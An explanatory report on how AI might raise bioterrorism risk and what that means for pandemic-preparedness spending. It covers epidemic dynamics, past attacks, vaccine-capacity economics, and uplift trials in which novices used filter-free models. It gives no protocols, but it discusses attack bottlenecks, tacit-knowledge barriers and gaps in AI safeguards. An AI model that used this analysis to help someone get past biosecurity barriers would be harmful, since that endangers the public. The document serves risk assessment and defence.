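# How concern about AI-enabled bioterrorism changes the case for investing in pandemic preparedness

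## What are the threat and the defences?

Pandemic preparedness is what governments and other bodies do before a dangerous disease spreads around the world, such as paying for vaccines and drugs, watching for outbreaks, improving the air in buildings and storing protective equipment. The usual argument for spending on it rests on natural pandemics. COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the United States alone, and the International Monetary Fund put its cost to the world economy at $12.5 trillion through 2024, according to *Going Viral*, an analysis of bioterrorism after COVID-19 from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In the last few years, biosecurity researchers and AI companies have added the argument that AI may help people produce dangerous pathogens on purpose, in which case preparedness would have to protect against attacks too.

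### Natural, accidental and deliberate epidemics

A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads worldwide. A natural pandemic begins when a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease) evolves or passes from animals to people without human design. A human-caused epidemic is one that people start, whether by accident or on purpose.

In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which is hard to explain unless it had been stored frozen. Many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Specialists call the prevention of accidental releases biosafety and the prevention of deliberate harm biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,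 2026) also makes this distinction.

Whether an epidemic was started deliberately is separate from whether its pathogen was engineered, meaning that people deliberately altered or built it. An attacker could release a natural pathogen, and an engineered one could accidentally escape from a laboratory.

Health authorities may not know at first whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. In *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism*, Koch, Lopes and colleagues (2020) found natural counterexamples to most of the signs that are supposed to reveal an attack. These signs include an unfamiliar location and several simultaneous starting points. The largest Ebola outbreak began naturally in a part of Africa that experts had considered free of the disease, and tularaemia, a bacterial infection, reached several districts of Kosovo at once in 1999–2000 without any attack. Conversely, some real attackers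 used quite common bacteria. Koch and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for natural and deliberate outbreaks together, since quick detection and response matter whatever the origin.

### How an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists express transmissibility as the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. *R*₀ is the value at the start, when nobody has immunity or takes precautions. To stop growth, measures must together prevent a fraction 1 − 1/*R*₀ of infections, which is half when *R*₀ is 2, two-thirds when it is 3, and four-fifths when it is 5. A measure that ends one epidemic may therefore only slow another with a higher *R*₀. The formula is a simplification, because some people infect dozens of others and most infect nobody.

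The fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. Early reports usually give the share of *diagnosed* people who die, which is higher because mild infections go uncounted. Neither figure is enough to estimate the death toll, which also depends on how easily the disease spreads. SARS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in 2002, killed about one in ten people diagnosed with it, but fewer than 800 in total. COVID-19 killed roughly 1 percent or less of those infected, and millions of people died.

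Doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double. It depends on *R* and on the generation time, the average gap between one person's infection and the infections which that person causes:

doubling time ≈ generation time × ln 2 / ln *R*

If a disease has a generation time of five days, infections multiply 64-fold in a month when *R* is 2 and 729-fold when *R* is 3. So the value of an alarm or a vaccine that comes a month sooner varies greatly from one disease to another.

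The last property is how long infected people can spread the disease without symptoms. Some never feel ill at all. SARS patients were most infectious well after they fell sick, so hospitals could end the outbreak by finding and isolating them. COVID-19 patients often infected others before they felt ill, and by April 2020, less than five months after the first alert, 185 countries had reported cases. HIV, the extreme example, spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. A long infectious period without symptoms weakens any defence that starts only when sick people go to a clinic.

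### The record of bioterrorism

*The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) defines bioterrorism as the intentional release of a biological agent against civilians for political, religious or other ideological reasons. It describes one of the largest such attacks in American history, in which members of a religious movement in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep residents from voting in a local election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

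Bioterrorist attacks are very rare. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 attacks with biological agents in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019. These attacks caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries and made up 0.02 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks. Of the 33, 21 took place in the United States. Counts vary with the definition used. *Going Viral* takes 38 events from the same database and 107 from a more specialised one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a list of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only deaths on that list were the five people killed by the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. Each of these counts includes far fewer deaths than an ordinary influenza season causes.

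No bioterrorist attack has caused a pandemic. *Going Viral* reports no evidence of any successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. Anthrax, the agent that Tin and colleagues found most often, does not normally pass from person to person, so an attack with it harms only the people exposed. Koch and colleagues also found no evidence that any attacker had used a pathogen modified to spread more easily or kill more people.

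Lack of ability explains part of this. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons and failed. It turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Motive explains another part. *Going Viral* points out that a group with a local or national cause has good reason to avoid a disease that would also infect its own supporters. Apocalyptic groups lack that reason. RISE, a small group in Chicago in the 1970s, wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists.

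The record of past attacks is decent evidence about the risk of small attacks but poor evidence about enormous ones. If the chance of a deliberate pandemic had been 1 percent in every year since 1970, there would still have been about a 60 percent chance of seeing none in fifty years. The record also comes from a period when producing a pathogen took rare skills, which AI might change.

### Two ways AI could matter

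AI's uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools such as the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two kinds of AI system that would provide different forms of uplift, and much of the later literature uses the same distinction.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained mostly on text. They can combine knowledge from scattered sources, explain it to non-experts, and raise points that the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink was concerned that this might enable more people to produce existing pathogens. Even the belief that the work had become easier could lead more groups to try it. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and rarely write down, is a barrier. Sandbrink expected AI to supply some of it, such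 as undocumented adjustments to a procedure, but little of the manual skill.

Biological design tools are more specialised. Developers train them on biological data, such as genetic sequences, and scientists use them, mostly for medical purposes, to predict how molecules behave or to propose new ones. The concern is that these tools might enable skilled people to design something worse than any known pathogen. Some biologists hypothesise that evolution forces a trade-off between how easily a pathogen spreads and how severely it harms its host. Sandbrink speculated in 2023 that design tools might one day make it possible to avoid this trade-off.

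Wider access would mainly make deliberate epidemics more frequent, while better design would make the worst of them more severe, with a higher *R*, a higher fatality rate or a longer period of symptom-free spread. The two could also combine if chatbots let less skilled people use the design tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 governments and international organisations support, describes AI agents that already run specialised biological software from plain-language instructions. It also reports continuing debate about whether AI mostly helps novices or mostly makes existing experts more efficient.

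Biological design with AI has advanced a good deal since 2023. Researchers have used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. But as of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which scientists had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed by experiment that it worked. They stress that this involves many separate achievements, because a new genetic sequence may not produce a living virus, and a living virus may not be able to infect people, let alone spread among them.

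Safeguards also differ between the two kinds of system. Several large developers added protections to their chatbots in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, treats the production of "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat in its February 2026 risk report. Most biological design tools come from developers who have added nothing comparable. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguard.

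Even when a company monitors use, intent can be hard to judge, because research that could make a pathogen more dangerous can also lead to a vaccine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harmful activity, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic did not name the scientists it had blocked, partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

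AI may strengthen the defence too. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that design tools could greatly shorten the search for vaccines and antibodies. It also argues that defenders have an advantage, because turning a computer design into a single protein, such as an antibody, is much easier than turning one into a working virus.

### Five kinds of preparedness

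Some defences are pathogen-specific and work only against certain pathogens or families of pathogens. Others are pathogen-agnostic and work even when no one knows what is spreading. Five measures come up repeatedly in the debate about AI.

Broad-spectrum vaccines would protect against a whole family of pathogens, such as coronaviruses, whereas an ordinary vaccine covers one pathogen or a few strains of it. They are still pathogen-specific, because a coronavirus vaccine would not protect against influenza.

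Antivirals are drugs that make it harder for a virus to multiply in the body. Researchers hope to find broad-spectrum antivirals, which act on features many viruses share. These would still be pathogen-specific, though they would work against a wider range of viruses, and they would have no effect on bacteria.

Wastewater surveillance tests sewage for genetic traces of pathogens, which can reveal an outbreak before patients reach a doctor. It is pathogen-specific when the laboratory tests for chosen pathogens and close to pathogen-agnostic when it uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample.

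Ventilation and filters improve indoor air, and far-UVC may too. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 222 nanometres that inactivates microbes, and its proponents want to install it in occupied rooms. Better indoor air helps against airborne diseases whatever the pathogen, but does little against diseases spread by food, water or insects.

Stockpiled protective equipment includes gowns, gloves, disposable masks and elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks that seal to the face and have replaceable filters. The same equipment can be used against different pathogens, and a government that bought enough beforehand can hand it out on the first day of an emergency.

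None of these measures was invented with AI in mind, and all of them would be useful in a natural pandemic. *Going Viral* holds that the response to a human-caused pandemic would probably not differ drastically from the response to a natural one. If that is right, the AI threat makes these measures more valuable but does not change their order of priority. But an attacker, unlike evolution, can look at which vaccines a country has stockpiled and pick a pathogen they do not cover, which would favour the pathogen-agnostic measures. Whether the AI threat justifies spending more on preparedness is therefore a separate question from whether it justifies spending the money on different things.

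## How strong is the case if only natural pandemics count?

Natural pandemics are a danger even without the added risk of AI-enabled attacks. If only natural pandemics count, the value of preparedness depends mainly on how much harm they do in an average year. That average is hard to measure because most years have no pandemic and a few have a catastrophic one. Insurers have the same difficulty with earthquakes and hurricanes, and some pandemic researchers have borrowed their methods.

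### From an exceedance curve to an annual loss

Expected annual loss is the average yearly harm from a kind of event. Analysts calculate it by weighting each possible size of event by its yearly probability. They start from an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that an event of at least each size begins in a given year (the exceedance probability).

Such a curve for respiratory pandemics comes from Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. In their model, the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 80,000 people is 6.8 percent. For more than 8 million deaths it is 4.5 percent, and for more than 100 million it is 0.6 percent. The chance of a pandemic that kills between 80,000 and 8 million people is therefore 6.8 − 4.5 = 2.3 percent. Multiplying that by the average death toll of the simulated pandemics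 in this range, 3.4 million, gives about 78,000 deaths a year. The same steps work for the larger sizes:

| Deaths in the pandemic | Yearly chance | Average deaths | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 to 8 million | 2.3% | 3.4 million | 0.08 million |
| 8 million to 100 million | 3.9% | 33 million | 1.3 million |
| More than 100 million | 0.6% | 180 million | 1.1 million |

The last column adds up to an expected annual loss of about 2.5 million deaths. Smaller outbreaks add almost nothing. A full calculation uses many more, narrower size ranges, which brings the sum closer to the area under the exceedance curve.

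In about 93 years out of 100, no pandemic in the table begins, so the result does not describe a typical year. Nearly half of the expected deaths come from pandemics that have a 0.6 percent chance of starting in any year, and there is the least evidence about these pandemics.

Small yearly chances add up. If the chance of such an event is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 0.6 percent becomes 14 percent over 25 years.

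### Estimates of the loss

Influenza is the easiest pandemic disease to forecast from history, because its outbreaks have followed a fairly constant pattern for 300 years. The economists Fan, Jamison and Summers used the record since 1700 to estimate in 2018 that influenza epidemics would cause an average of 720,000 deaths and about $500 billion in losses a year, according to *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues. About 15 percent of that sum is lost economic output, and most of the rest is the value placed on the lives lost. The estimate leaves out every other pathogen, but it may overstate the danger of influenza because treatment has improved.

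Madhav and colleagues also wanted to cover coronaviruses, which have a much shorter pandemic record, so they simulated outbreaks instead of counting past ones. Their model simulates the next year 100,000 times. It draws properties such as transmissibility at random from ranges that fit past epidemics, then tracks each outbreak as travel spreads it around the world, allowing for vaccines and other responses. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the 2.5 million expected deaths and coronaviruses for 890,000. Ebola and similar fevers, which the team modelled separately, add only 26,000. The model leaves out bacterial diseases, insect-borne diseases, pathogens unknown to science, laboratory accidents and attacks.

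Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, which makes another one within 25 years about as likely as not. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 6.5 million reported deaths they give for COVID-19. On their own curve, the chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths is 4.5 percent, and a chance of 2 to 3 percent corresponds to between 20 million and 35 million deaths. The figure makes more sense if it refers to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate of 27 million excess deaths by December 2023.

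In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) pooled 395 epidemics of different diseases from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern drugs ended many of them early. For the 182 with a known death toll and duration, they calculated intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Among the more severe epidemics, intensity followed a power law with an exponent of 0.71, so each tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times less likely (10^0.71 ≈ 5). To estimate the risk today, they combined this curve with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019.

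With an exponent below 1, deaths rise faster than probability falls, so the expected annual loss would be infinite if the power law continued forever. The size of the human population sets a limit, but the expected loss still depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the curve.

The first published estimates of pandemic frequency were also too high. Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic of COVID-19's intensity would occur every 59 years on average, and one of the 1918 influenza's intensity every 400 years. They later found an error in their computer code, as they note in *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), and the journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected intervals are 129 and 877 years. The estimated chance of living through a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would have been without control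 measures also fell, from 38 percent to 17 percent over a 100-year life. The 38 percent figure still appears in a summary box on the first page of the corrected paper.

An interval of 129 years means a yearly chance of about 0.8 percent, well below the 2 to 3 percent from the simulations. The real gap is wider because Marani and colleagues measured COVID-19 by reported deaths, which lowers the severity a pandemic needs to be counted.

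To compare deaths with money, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is what people are willing to pay for small cuts in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $1.3 million to prevent one expected death. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated that the world should expect to lose more than $800 billion a year to pandemics. In a 2023 version, with newer figures from Marani's team, they lowered this to $712 billion:

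- Deaths account for $519 billion, or 73 percent, at $1.3 million per statistical life.
- Lost economic output accounts for $112 billion. The economists projected it from the relationship between death rates and output in five past epidemics, including the 1918 influenza and COVID-19.
- Lost schooling accounts for $81 billion, which they projected from school closures during COVID-19 and the effect of education on later wages.

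Dividing $519 billion by $1.3 million gives about 400,000 deaths a year. That is little more than half of the 720,000 that Fan, Jamison and Summers expected from influenza alone, and less than a sixth of the 2.5 million in the simulations. The later dollar total is still higher than Fan, Jamison and Summers's because it uses a higher value per death. Halving that value would reduce the later total to about $450 billion. At $1.3 million per death, the 2.5 million deaths in the simulations would represent a loss of more than $3 trillion a year.

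### The case for vaccine capacity

Even when the expected loss from natural pandemics is large, governments need to know how much of it a measure would prevent and what the measure would cost before deciding whether to fund it.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated how strong this case is for spare vaccine manufacturing capacity. In most countries, supply was the main obstacle to fast vaccination against COVID-19. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, vaccination rates were below 50 percent worldwide and below 8 percent in Africa. Their proposed programme would create capacity for 24 billion extra doses a year. If more capacity were also built during the pandemic, this would be enough to vaccinate 70 percent of the world's population within six months.

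The programme would cost about $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain. Between pandemics, manufacturers could use the new capacity for routine vaccines, or governments could pay them to keep spare production lines ready, as Germany arranged with five companies in 2022.

The economists compared this programme with waiting until a pandemic begins. They used present values, which count future money as worth less than money today, and considered only the next pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19. The table gives their results in billions of 2019 dollars.

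| | With advance capacity | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 48 | 21 | 27 |
| Expected benefit | 636 | 199 | 437 |
| Net benefit | 587 | 178 | 409 |

The programme has a net present value of more than $400 billion, and the extra benefit is about 16 times the extra cost. Income from renting out the capacity in normal years keeps the expected cost below the purchase price. Governments would also spend $32 billion less on emergency construction once the pandemic began.

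Nearly all of the benefit comes from speed. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate that a 70 percent effective COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth as much as a 95 percent effective one that arrived two months later. They report that the programme would cost about $4,000 per year of life saved, even if its only benefit were fewer deaths. That is a third of the world's average income per person, which makes it highly cost-effective by a common standard in health economics.

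The calculation has a wide margin for error. If a pandemic did only a tenth of the assumed damage, the extra benefit would be about $44 billion, still more than the extra cost of $27 billion. Rarer pandemics would also narrow the margin, because the world would pay for maintenance for longer before it needed the capacity. The benefit also depends on scientists finding a vaccine that works, which may be harder with an engineered pathogen.

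### Why markets do not provide it

Vaccine companies do not build this capacity themselves because they would receive only a small part of its value. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others and helps businesses reopen, but few people would pay extra for benefits that go to strangers. Selling a treatment to someone already ill can also be more profitable than selling that person a vaccine beforehand.

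Political pressure keeps prices low during an emergency, when many people find large profits repugnant. In 2022 a course of COVID-19 vaccine sold for less than $60, though one estimate put its value to society at $6,200. A company that builds a factory before regulators approve its vaccine may lose the whole investment if the vaccine fails, and at these prices it gains little if the vaccine succeeds. A high price per dose would not solve the problem, because the company would earn the same whether it delivered early or late. Glennerster, Che and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay most of the cost of production capacity directly and also promise to buy the vaccine.

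Research that one country pays for helps every other country, so each government is tempted to let others pay. A country that pays for manufacturing capacity, though, can be supplied first. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan calculated that the United States would gain $47 billion, or $141 per resident, in the next significant pandemic even if it were the only country to invest. Brazil would gain $57 per resident. The temptation to leave the cost to others therefore cannot fully explain why governments hold back. Madhav and colleagues point to a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which money arrives after a crisis and soon stops, partly because voters cannot see the benefit of avoiding a disaster.

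### Do the models exaggerate?

The most detailed criticism of the simulations is *When models and reality clash* (2024) by REPPARE, a University of Leeds research group that studies the evidence for pandemic spending. REPPARE wrote it for New Zealand's official inquiry into COVID-19, which had received an earlier version of the paper by Madhav and colleagues. The published version of that paper contains answers to several of REPPARE's objections, though it is not a direct reply.

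Pandemics with more than 100 million deaths account for 45 percent of the expected loss, and REPPARE's main objection is that none may have happened in the past 500 years. Madhav and colleagues answer that a short record tends to understate the risk of very rare events. This is reasonable, and it also applies to bioterrorism. If the risk is 0.6 percent a year, a century without such a pandemic is more likely than not. The 1918 influenza may also be a counterexample to REPPARE's claim. Scaled up to today's population, its death toll would be between 87 million and 433 million, according to figures that REPPARE quotes from the earlier paper.

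The argument then depends on whether modern medicine would prevent a repeat of 1918. REPPARE thinks it largely would, because most of the victims probably died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and doctors can now treat these with antibiotics. Madhav and colleagues allow for medical technology in their simulations, but they take many of their assumptions from past epidemics, so they may overestimate how deadly the worst cases would be. The objection applies even more directly to Marani's power law, which uses only epidemics from before 1946, and therefore to the $712 billion estimate. But antibiotics do not stop a virus that kills by itself, and COVID-19 killed many millions of people decades after antibiotics came into use.

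REPPARE also objects to counting deaths instead of years of life lost. A death at 85 usually takes away far fewer years than a death at 5, and health services often set priorities accordingly. In the simulations, 710,000 of the 2.5 million expected deaths are among people aged 20 to 39, whereas COVID-19 mostly killed the old. REPPARE considers the simulated ages unrealistically young. Madhav and colleagues respond that the ages vary between pandemics, and the 1918 influenza did kill many young adults. Still, REPPARE is right that a plain count of deaths is a poor way to compare pandemics with tuberculosis or malaria. The objection matters less for vaccine capacity, since the figure of $4,000 per year of life saved already accounts for age.

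Two of the other criticisms affect the result less. REPPARE argues that outbreaks seem to be increasing largely because laboratories have become better at detecting them. That may be so, but the estimate of 2.5 million deaths is for next year and does not assume that outbreaks will keep increasing. REPPARE also points out that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory. If it did, some of the risk would move from natural to human-caused epidemics, but a vaccine factory would be just as useful.

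Outsiders can't easily determine whether the estimates are exaggerated, or by how much. Most of Madhav's team work or have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that keeps the model's code private. The published margins of error cover only the randomness of the simulations, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

### How far the case stands

The estimates of expected deaths range from about 400,000 to 2.5 million a year, and REPPARE's criticisms are a good reason to prefer the lower end. The case for vaccine capacity does not depend on the higher estimates. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan based their case on the historical record, and the benefits of vaccine capacity would exceed its costs even if pandemics were considerably milder than they assumed.

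The case for preparedness as a whole is less certain. The World Health Organization and the World Bank have estimated that the world needs to spend $31.1 billion a year on it. Against an expected loss of $712 billion, that spending would pay for itself if it prevented a little over 4 percent of the loss. If the true loss were a tenth as large, the spending would have to prevent 44 percent, which is much harder to believe. The other measures also each need their own evidence, because the result for vaccine factories tells us little about them.

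Even a programme that passes this test may not be the best use of the money. REPPARE warns that pandemic spending could draw funds away from diseases that kill people every year, such as tuberculosis, which kills 1.3 million annually. Some health programmes in poor countries, such as handing out mosquito nets, save a year of life for far less than $4,000. This objection is stronger when the preparedness money comes from foreign aid than when rich countries would otherwise spend it at home.

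Natural pandemics alone therefore justify at least some large investments that governments have not made. If a programme's benefits are already 16 times its costs, it is worth funding with or without an added risk of attack. That risk could matter more in deciding how much to spend on each measure, and whether to fund measures that natural pandemics only just justify.

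## How much does AI raise the chance of a deliberate epidemic?

To start an epidemic deliberately, someone has to want to, obtain a pathogen that spreads, and release it before the police find out. AI could affect all three, but most research has been on whether chatbots can help untrained people do the laboratory work, which can be tested safely with harmless organisms. No experiment can measure how many people would attempt an attack, so every estimate of the overall risk rests largely on judgement.

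### A trial with novices

The largest experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), comes from Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in biology. It randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

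For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, with nobody teaching them, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, so AI did not raise the completion rate.

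The results for the separate tasks differ slightly from the main result. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached almost every intermediate step that the researchers recorded. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight.

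The trial was better at ruling out a dramatic effect than a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but with so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial concludes that the risk looks lower than most experts had thought, but that such trials may underestimate what people can do with AI in real life.

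The other laboratory evidence is thin. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work. Hong and colleagues count it among the studies with ten or fewer participants, too few to detect a modest effect.

### Why AI did not help more

Chatbots may have failed to help novices in the lab because the novices lacked manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply, or because the chatbots gave bad advice. Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, and report that the advice was often wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

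They looked most closely at the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. People can make these choices at a computer, so the problem should have suited AI. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces but only 12 completed the task, so the rest appeared to have failed at the laboratory work.

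According to the notebooks, many participants asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the 56 used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent, compared with 21 percent for all 56. This was the only one of the five tasks on which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and had succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who started with a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, some failures that looked like a lack of manual skill were due to poor advice, and advice can improve quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important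 mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

AI helped novices much more with tasks that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI raised their accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. (The study's headline figure, 4.16 times, is a ratio of odds.) On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts without it.

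This study used models from about the same time as the Active Site trial, so newer AI does not explain the difference. The type of task is a better explanation. On one long virology problem, the AI group did no better than the internet group. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper and did not need to search for it. The study is small, and only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests. Even so, it fits with the laboratory results, because AI is good at finding and explaining knowledge but novices lack more than that.

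### The dispute about tacit knowledge

Sceptics say would-be attackers lack tacit knowledge. Biologists have long published detailed instructions for many procedures that trained people still find hard to repeat. If the sceptics are right, a chatbot that gives better instructions does not raise the chance of a deliberate epidemic much.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and a whole procedure in weeks or months, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to causing harm do not require it. They also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that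 thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition every year.

The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected novices to find growing human cells hard because it requires careful handling and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. However, very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, even with everything they needed in the room. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

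Using Jia and colleagues' argument to show that AI is dangerous raises another difficulty. If basic skills are easy to acquire, many people could already have acquired them without AI. That would make the existing risk higher but leave less for AI to add. It would also suggest that attacks are so rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to carry them out.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that AI can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons, based on examples of models' answers. Such examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but not how often people who follow it succeed. In the Active Site trial, about one in twenty did, on tasks easier than a real attack.

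### What forecasters expect

Researchers have asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability of an epidemic, because experiments on novices do not measure it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts thought safeguards could remove most of this increase.

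Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had reached that level. They used a slightly broader definition, which also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate of the risk was again 0.3 percent, which suggests that o3's result did not raise the experts' estimate to 1.5 percent.

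The comparison is rough because the two surveys may have reached different people. But another result from the first survey also suggests that the 1.5 percent estimate is unreliable. The median expert gave a lower risk, 1.25 percent, for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, even though that would be far more alarming than a high test score.

Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the Active Site results. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

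Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the real results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Such a small change after such a surprising result suggests that most respondents did not think the risk depended mainly on novices' laboratory skills. When they imagined a future trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate rose only to 0.7 percent.

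The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

### A model of lone attackers

Asking people for one overall number does not reveal where they disagree. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, therefore split the risk into six parts. Righetti, who is also one of the senior authors of the Active Site trial, considered only attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies:

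1. the number of people with enough education and money to try
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it
4. the share who would want to do it in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
6. the average number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated the first four separately for three groups. Where the table has two figures, the second applies if AI becomes a good coach for both the laboratory work and the planning.

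| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's own tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the equation and the results treat it as the share who succeed.)

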